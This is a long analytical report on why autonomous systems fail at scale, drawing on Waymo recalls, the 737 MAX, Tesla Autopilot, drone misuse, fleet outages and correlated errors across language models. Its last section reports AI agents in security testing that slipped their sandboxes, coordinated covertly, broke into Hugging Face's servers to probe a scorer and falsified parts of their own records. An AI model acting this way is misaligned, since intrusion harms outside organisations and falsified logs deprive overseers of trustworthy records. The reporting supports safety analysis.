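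In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributes the defect to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Steering away from a hazard, which is usually sensible on a freeway, could in this case take a car into a lane with workers in it.

Waymo paused freeway service in May and began installing new software on 16 June. According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. However, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Engadget, 2026) dates the return to July, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it as news on 29 July. Waymo expanded its California service area in August and added freeways in Austin in September.

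More cars entered closed lanes that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describe the November recall documents. Those documents and the June filing give the following sequence.

| Reported entries into closed lanes or zones | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|
| 6 in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April | Limited freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
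| 7 in the Bay Area, on 18 May | Paused freeway service, issued a recall and updated every driverless car by 29 June |
| 8 between 1 October and 6 November | Changed the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 3 on 9 November | Withdrew from freeways, after California's order of 11 November |

The order came after three Waymos entered an active construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November and another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* quotes the state's Department of Motor Vehicles as calling Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department stressed to CBS News that the new incidents had come after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. Kreitmann's list of differences a year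 earlier had included both subjects of the order, construction and police activity. Waymo had foreseen these situations in general, but its testing had not made the cars reliable in every form of them.

The repairs may still have done some good. Freeway service grew after the summer repair, and the June filing gives no freeway mileage, so nobody can tell from it whether the incident rate fell. But the details of the incidents suggest why a repair for one might not prevent the next. For example, a car that now obeys ramp-closure signs may still misread a gap between cones.

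Waymo replied that the November construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. It said the same about all the closed-lane events behind the November recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This is evidence about the expected harm, but eleven entries are a very small sample. Even if they were independent, eleven entries without a collision would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision probability of nearly one in four per entry. The evidence is weaker still because several cars drove into the same zone together. Waymo's rate of injury crashes per mile, which compares very favorably with the human rate, does not count these failures.

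On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Both included its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while the June recall had applied only to the fifth. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The second concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November.

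Waymo told CBS News that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which in effect moves its freeway driving from deployment back to trial. It has kept growing elsewhere, and in early December it opened the service to riders aged 13 to 17 in six more cities, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

Two other Waymo recalls show the same difficulty on ordinary roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) notes that on faster roads a car might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. Waymo also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the repair worked. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said it had installed the repair.

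### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Waymo, the people who know the software's limits work for the company that runs the fleet. Boeing sells its aircraft to airlines, whose pilots learn how the planes work from manuals and training. On the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, the manuals left out a system that could move part of the tail without a command from the pilots.

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. An early version could turn the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees at a time, but during development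 Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight and raised that limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the pilots corrected its action with the trim switches on their control columns, it could act again five seconds later.

Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Pilots who already flew the older 737 needed only a short computer course. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training light. According to the 2020 report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Most of the fleet also lacked a working alert for when the two sensors disagreed, because a software error made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional display.

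The safety analysis still depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and start to correct it within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser's movement but not to the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real failure, the control column would shake and warnings about airspeed and altitude would appear while the stabiliser was moving.

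On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely. The next day, another crew flying the same aircraft countered MCAS more than twenty times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. By then the FAA had sent airlines instructions for dealing with the fault, and this crew did switch off the motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand, and after they restored the power MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB later complained that the Ethiopian investigators had said too little about the crew's performance, including their failure to reduce engine power.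 Whatever the crew's share of the blame, the aircraft's safety in service depended on how ordinary crews reacted to a confusing failure, and Boeing's tests had not measured those reactions.

Within weeks of the first MAX crash, FAA engineers calculated that if MCAS was not changed, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. They expected the fleet to number about 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 to 45 years. The FAA had this estimate before the second crash and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would deal with the fault correctly.

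If the estimate had been right, the fewer than 400 aircraft then in service would have had only about a 1% chance of a second such crash during the four months that ended with one. The assumption about crews could explain most of the gap between the estimate and what happened. Of the three crews known to have faced the fault, two lost the aircraft. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but if the true share were anywhere near two in three, the expected number of crashes would be more than sixty times the FAA's figure, and a second crash within months would not be surprising.

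Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once per event. Pilots now have to train for the fault in a simulator.

### Supervising a machine that rarely fails

The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Controlled experiments suggest that even people who know they are supervising a machine often miss its failures.

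In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines for faults. The volunteers had to catch any fault that the system missed. Those whose system performed at a constant level caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system alternated between good and poor performance caught about 82%. The volunteers monitored well when it was their only task but had trouble when they had other work to do, and most people want automation so that they can do other work.

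In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when the automation failed. This decline was greatest when the automation chose or carried out actions rather than just presenting information.

In a 2014 review, Joost de Winter and colleagues looked at how many side tasks drivers completed on a screen in the car. Drivers completed 112% as many as in manual driving when they used adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed, and 261% as many with highly automated driving. This was a reasonable use of the time that automation freed, but the drivers also watched the road less.

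Making drivers look at the road may not be enough to prevent crashes. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), several of them at Volvo, put 76 people on a test track in cars that drove themselves very reliably under supervision. After about half an hour, a stationary object appeared in the lane and the car did not react to it. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object, although they were looking at it and many had their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it.

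Habits also change over weeks, which a short trial would miss. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave volunteers cars with driver assistance for a month. Drivers using a Volvo system that helped with both steering and speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The Volvo group had only ten drivers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

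Training can improve supervision to some extent. Jennifer Bahner and colleagues (2008) found that people who encountered errors deliberately introduced into an automated aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some still followed it when its diagnosis was wrong.

Less attentive supervision can cancel much of an improvement in the software. Suppose engineers cut the number of errors tenfold, but supervisors, who now see errors much less often, go from missing one in ten to missing one in two. Harm per mile then falls by only half. A company that measured the new software with alert test drivers and assumed customers would be just as alert would expect a 90% drop.

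In 2013, when Waymo was still a Google project, it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways under supervision. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had recorded some of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour, even though they knew they were trying out a prototype. The company gave up on cars that needed a watchful driver and worked on cars that would not need one.

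### Driver assistance in customers' hands

Other manufacturers did sell such products. NHTSA spent nearly three years investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and closed the case in April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to respond. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of these.

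NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. It concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system as capable as Autopilot, which left a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. These findings explain how crashes happened, but they don't include a crash rate because NHTSA had no complete count of crashes or of miles driven with Autopilot on.

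In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars and added more warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA opened a new inquiry four months later, partly because crashes had continued in cars with the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

Customers can also use a system in conditions it was not designed for. After a 2016 crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were built to handle. The board raised the issue again after a Tesla in Mountain View, California, steered into a damaged highway barrier in 2018 and killed its driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. Tesla held that an attentive driver decides where the system is safe to use. That approach relies on the driver's judgement instead of enforcing the limits that Tesla's engineers knew about.

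### Drones and the purposes of their users

Some users understand a system well and want it for something its designer never intended. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched more than a hundred small drones from trucks inside Russia and attacked several air bases. The drones ran on ArduPilot, free autopilot software that hobbyists began writing in the late 2000s. The project's rules bar its developers from knowingly helping anyone use it in weapons. Jason Short, one of its creators, wrote after the attack that he had just wanted to make flying robots.

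Commercial manufacturers have not been able to choose their users either. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 because it did not want its drones used in combat. Both armies continued to get them through intermediaries.

The failure rate a designer measures is a poor guide to the harm from uses like these, because the harm comes when the drone works. Software that reliably keeps a cyclist in frame can also keep a soldier in view. Both uses would pass the designer's tests, and making the software more reliable would make the second more dangerous.

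Most of these drones have little autonomy. ArduPilot holds an aircraft steady and can fly it along a route, but it doesn't pick targets. The most common military addition is terminal guidance, in which a pilot chooses a target on a screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research organisation, reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024. That was roughly 0.5% of the country's nearly two million drones that year. She put the hit rate at 10% to 20% under manual control and 70% to 80% with autonomous guidance. These figures come from people in the field rather than controlled trials, but they help explain the demand. In July 2025 Auterion, a drone-software company, announced a US-funded contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000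 guidance kits, more than three times the number of drones with AI functions that Ukraine bought in 2024.

There is much less evidence of drones that choose their own targets in combat. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which it described as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drone had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer says an operator has to order each attack. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets on its own using a commercially available Nvidia computer. Investigators can identify a drone's computer from the wreckage but can rarely tell whether a person chose the target. Manufacturers and armies also have reasons to exaggerate what their own or the enemy's drones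 can do.

The number of groups that could use such software has grown quickly. The Institute for Economics and Peace counted 91 non-state groups that carried out drone attacks in 2023, up from six in 2018. Most of them probably used drones that a person steered or that flew to a fixed point. Adding guidance to such a drone takes a small computer, a camera and software, and the software costs almost nothing to copy.

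## Why identical copies fail together

Copying an autonomous system's software also copies its faults. If one driverless car misreads a certain kind of road sign, every car with the same software will probably misread it too. A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or event makes many copies fail at the same time.

The copies usually share more than code. A robotaxi company's cars tend to use the same maps and servers, depend on the same remote staff, receive the same updates and have the same security holes. Cars in one city also face the same storms, power cuts and traffic jams. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that sat in the same holiday gridlock in July 2026 until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours.

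### The risk that averaging leaves behind

A large fleet is normally more predictable than a small one because some cars' bad luck offsets other cars' good luck. Shared faults limit how far this goes. Suppose that the harm each copy causes in a year has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it spreads around its average), and that the harms from any two copies have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 is what independent copies would have, and with a correlation of 1 all the copies do well or badly together. For N copies,

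variance of the average harm per copy = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

This follows from the variance of the total. That variance is the sum of N terms of σ², one for each copy, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of copies. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average. As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so adding copies never brings the variance below ρσ². The table gives the variance as a percentage of σ².

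| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 2.98% | 11.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.10% | 10.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | 1.002% | 10.002% |

Even a small correlation between failures can matter a great deal in a large fleet. In an earlier example, a shared fault had a one-in-ten chance each year of disabling 2,000 of 50,000 vehicles on the same afternoon. If the fault strikes vehicles at random, the correlation between any two is only about 0.036. A vehicle's chance of failing in a given year is 0.4%, which rises to 4% if we learn that another vehicle failed that year. Someone comparing vehicles in pairs might well overlook this, but it raises the standard deviation of the fleet's yearly failures to 600, compared with 14 if the vehicles failed independently.

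### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm its choice first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power outage, and that "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed the replies. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

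At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), though two hours earlier it had told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still operating. One passenger told Fortune (2025) that he waited about three minutes for customer support, then gave up and walked home.

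Waymo's explanation is the only inside account, and it gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times. Before Waymo published it, outside experts told Axios they suspected a loss of mobile coverage. Tech Brew later reported that the mobile network had also gone down, which Waymo's account does not mention, so both problems may have contributed. Koopman, the driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

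A prototype car that waits for a person's advice as a precaution delays only itself, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block the streets that firefighters need. Testing cars one at a time would not reveal this problem, because each car would be doing what its designers intended.

### How many people it takes to answer

Some hypothetical numbers show how a procedure that suits a trial can fail in a large fleet. The number of remote staff who are busy at an average moment is

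staff = vehicles × length of a request/time between requests

Suppose each request takes one person a minute to handle and each vehicle makes one every two hours. A fleet of 50,000 vehicles then keeps about 417 people busy on average. If the requests arrive independently, a staff of 460 would be enough about 98% of the time, so the company needs a margin of only 10%. But if some event made every vehicle send a request every five minutes, the company would need 10,000 people.

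With only 460, more than 90% of the vehicles would be waiting within 15 minutes, and the wait for an answer would level off at about an hour and 45 minutes. Unlike a blackout in one city, a faulty map or update could affect a fleet spread over many.

A trial fleet of 50 vehicles needs less than half of one person's time on an ordinary day and 10 people in the surge. Demand rises 24-fold in both fleets, but a company could probably find 10 people among the engineers in the building. The trial might therefore get through a blackout without anyone learning that the procedure would not scale.

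Keeping thousands of people on standby for a rare emergency would be very expensive, so companies have reason to reduce requests instead. Waymo chose to send its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". If each vehicle in the hypothetical fleet made one request an hour during an outage, 833 people would be enough.

This remedy reduces human checking, so any error in how the software judges dark signals could affect the whole fleet. Even if all 7,000 crossings in San Francisco were safe and independent, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about one in 2,300 crossings. Each car there crossed seven dark signals on average. If 50,000 cars did the same in a wider blackout, a failure rate of one in 2,300 would mean about 150 failures. A person had also approved some of the 7,000 crossings, so not all of them test the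 software's own judgement.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote operations and for backup staff during major failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles was already drafting standards for how remote drivers respond. Regulators could also require extra permits for large fleets.

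### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped across Wuhan, some in the fast lanes of expressways. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites media reports of at least 100 stranded cars. Traffic police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the cars.

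One passenger, Lu Guanggu, spent nearly two hours on a journey that usually takes 20 minutes. His car stopped on an elevated road, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. About half an hour later, the car played a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency-call system responded. Tech Brew reported that other passengers could not get the emergency-call systems in their cars to work.

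Baidu had given no public explanation when Wang's report appeared. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central systems, since a fault in the driving software was less likely to stop so many at once. His explanation fits the recorded message, but it is an outsider's guess. Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city, so the reported number is about a tenth of the fleet. If a central system did fail, the failure was partial, many cars were off the road, or the count missed many stopped cars.

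In San Francisco the shared weakness was a queue for human advice, and in Wuhan it was probably a data connection. In both cities the damage depended heavily on what a car did when no answer came. Zhu argued that a car that gets no answer should be able to pull over by itself. This would keep most of the cars out of moving traffic, though it would not prevent the shared fault.

### One bad update

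Companies often find it convenient to send a software update to every copy at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike did this with a small file of detection rules for Windows computers. The new rules used 21 pieces of information, but CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so the mismatch had caused no trouble. This time the program tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

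CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the fault had hit 8.5 million machines by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike would normally have delivered the repair online, but many of the machines crashed again each time they restarted, often before they could download it. Technicians had to go to those machines and delete the file by hand.

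CrowdStrike had relied on an automated check that contained an error, and on the good record of earlier files of the same kind. Releasing the file to 1% of the machines first would have limited the damage to about 85,000 computers, provided that somebody was watching for crashes and stopped the release. CrowdStrike later began releasing such files in stages.

Staged rollouts are less likely to catch faults that seldom appear. Suppose an update gives each vehicle a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any day, and a company tries it on 500 vehicles. The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 39% on the first day and reaches 95% after six days. If the fault needs a rare trigger, such as a certain kind of storm, a first stage in dry weather will miss it.

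A slow release also leaves the old fault in place for longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on the Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, shows that the company released its correction in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, and the last of the cited violations happened by 14 November, while the release was under way.

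### The 2015 Jeep recall

An attacker can choose when a shared fault takes effect and how many copies it reaches. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee while the journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a motorway near St Louis. They got in through the mobile connection of the car's entertainment system and disabled the accelerator. They could also disable the brakes at low speed. The Jeep had a human driver, but a driverless car with a similar weakness would have nobody on board to notice or respond.

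Greenberg had agreed to the demonstration, but Miller and Valasek could have reached any car with the same weakness on the same mobile network. They estimated that there were between 292,000 and 471,000 of them. Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners USB drives with new software to install. Sprint, the mobile operator, also blocked the connection the attack used, which protected all the cars at once, including those whose owners never installed the update.

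A clean driving record would have been little evidence about this risk, because nobody had been attacking the cars. A larger fleet also makes an attack more worthwhile. An attack that costs $1 million to develop works out to $20,000 per vehicle for a fleet of 50 and $20 per vehicle for a fleet of 50,000. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, who work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names, include this effect in a mathematical model of AI agents that share one underlying model. They find that the risk from attack grows with the number of agents if the attacker's gain also grows with that number and the cost of the attack does not. They treat a bad update as a simpler case, a shared shock whose timing nobody chose.

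### One repair for every copy

Common software also allows a company to correct every copy on the same day. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and carried on. According to GovTech, Waymo later said that the car "was pulled into an active waterway". The recall filing with NHTSA covers 3,791 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect. Waymo changed the operating limits of every one on the day of the incident. It owned them all, so it didn't have to find and contact other owners.

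Fiat Chrysler had no such control in 2015. The problem is even worse with human drivers, because no agency can teach them all overnight to recognise deep water.

Waymo could make the repair quickly only once it treated the event as a fleet-wide problem. Another of its cars had been caught in high water in San Antonio about two weeks earlier, but Waymo imposed the new limits only after the second incident. The limits were also temporary. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the final remedy was still in development and required Waymo to file a description of it.

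In the meantime, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. A month later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the official flash-flood advisory went out, as AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports. One passenger's car got stuck in water three times on one trip, and remote staff had to reverse it out twice. Waymo told the newspaper that it does not rely on official alerts alone. By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

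More cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco that November (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The April limits may well have prevented other incidents on fast roads, but the effectiveness of a restriction sent to every car depends on the information behind it. When a storm arrives before the warning, every car in the area has the same trouble judging the water.

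### Whether different AI models fail independently

Evidence from language models suggests that using several different systems, in the hope that one will be right where another is wrong, protects a company against shared faults less than one might expect.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models on public test questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Errors overlapped more among models with shared characteristics and among more accurate models.

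In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain part of the shortfall, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so majority voting discarded a correct answer on about 14% of all questions.

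Shared errors matter more when models act, because their actions can add up. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then used the variance formula above to measure how much the remaining parts moved together. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were added. The implied correlation is about 0.48, so an unlimited number of such models would smooth out errors only about as well as two independent ones.

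Ross and colleagues also claim that using more providers does not address the main cause. In their data, pairs of more capable models were more correlated, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. The floor supports the claim that using several providers doesn't remove the correlation, because the models came from four companies. But changing provider could still have a worthwhile effect. The seven models form 21 pairs, and their list of models implies that only three of those pairs came from the same company, which is far too few to rule one out. Kim and colleagues, with a much larger set of models, did find that shared characteristics matter.

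In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, the similarity of language models could help or harm pricing, depending on the information they received. When the information was sound, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model received commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, a market with only language models had an average pricing error five to seven times as large as one with only random traders.

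The experiment partly measured whether the models would follow bad advice, because the commentary told them to trade on the lower value. Each simulated market contained copies of just one language model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same thing would happen outside a simple market with one asset.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk, so it must be reduced beforehand by limiting dependence on any single model. For irreversible harm, this conclusion follows almost directly from their assumption that no review can intercept the harmful action. If a person or a program can stop a trade before it goes through, monitoring should still help. If different models make many of the same mistakes, spreading the work among them will remove only part of the shared risk.

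Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by provider. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' answers together. A large saving means the two sets of answers share many patterns. They corrected for patterns that come only from using the same characters equally often, then compared the models' errors on ten separate sets of test questions.

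The most different pairs of models had 48% less correlated failure than the most similar pairs, although they still failed together more often than chance would predict. When similarity was judged by the meaning of the answers instead, correlated failure barely differed between the most and least similar pairs. Tieman and Markou account for wrong answers that nearly every model tends to give, which makes their measure fairer than a simple count of matching errors. They have not yet tested whether a group of models chosen this way performs better.

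### When copies react to one another

Copies can also fail together without sharing a fault, because what one does changes the situation for the rest. If each failure sets off an average of m others, and m is below 1, a single failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − m) failures, including the first. That is 2 when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the chain may continue until it runs out of copies. Scale can raise m, since a stalled robotaxi is more likely to trap another when there are more of them on the street. Nagaraj and Lee model these chains of failures separately from a shared shock, and show that agents can start to move together just because they copy one another more under stress.

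The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-known example. According to US regulators, a large investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

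Prices collapsed within minutes, briefly erasing nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to Ross and colleagues, who attribute the crash to algorithms with similar rules of thumb. Similar rules probably contributed, but the programs belonged to different firms and were not identical copies. The regulators' account relies on each program's trades becoming a signal for others to trade. Experts still disagree about how much the original sale mattered. US authorities later prosecuted a London trader whose fake orders they said had contributed to the crash.

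The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The pause broke the chain of reactions and gave buyers time to return, so prices stabilised and then began to recover. A pause would not have helped the computers that CrowdStrike's file disabled, because each would have crashed even if no other computer had. Operators therefore need to know whether their systems are triggering one another's failures or each failing on its own. Some events involve both, including the San Francisco stoppage, where waiting cars added to the congestion around the others, and perhaps the 2026 test incidents in which groups of AI agents influenced one another.

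## When the prototype is already dangerous

A prototype can already be dangerous if a single copy can cause large harm, reach outside systems or multiply easily. Engineers usually treat the prototype as the safe stage, but that assumption suits systems like a delivery robot in a fenced yard, where one copy can do only small, local harm and the test site contains it.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The test arrangements failed to protect Herzberg, but the harm was limited to one crash, and Uber took its other test cars off the road within a day.

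A software prototype can reach mass scale without anyone deploying it. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released an experimental program that spread from computer to computer on its own. He had set it to copy itself far too often, and it overloaded the machines it reached. In about a day it infected 6,000 computers by the usual estimate, or about a tenth of the internet at the time.

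AI agents can also access outside systems, and they cost little to copy. In July 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number of agents launched in these tests in the tens of thousands. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that agents had improvised in a shared software service. About 700 of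 these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% joined the board and about 3.5% joined the attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for answers. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company, and the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents that found the board declined to join in and wrote that the activity was unethical.

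According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They gained administrator-level access to one group of machines, took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Some agents also copied private data into a public dataset. Others took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

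The agents also learned to falsify parts of their records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A test driver can trust that a car has not rewritten its log, but people testing agents like these need a record that the agents cannot alter. METR's figures are limited because its investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without explanation.

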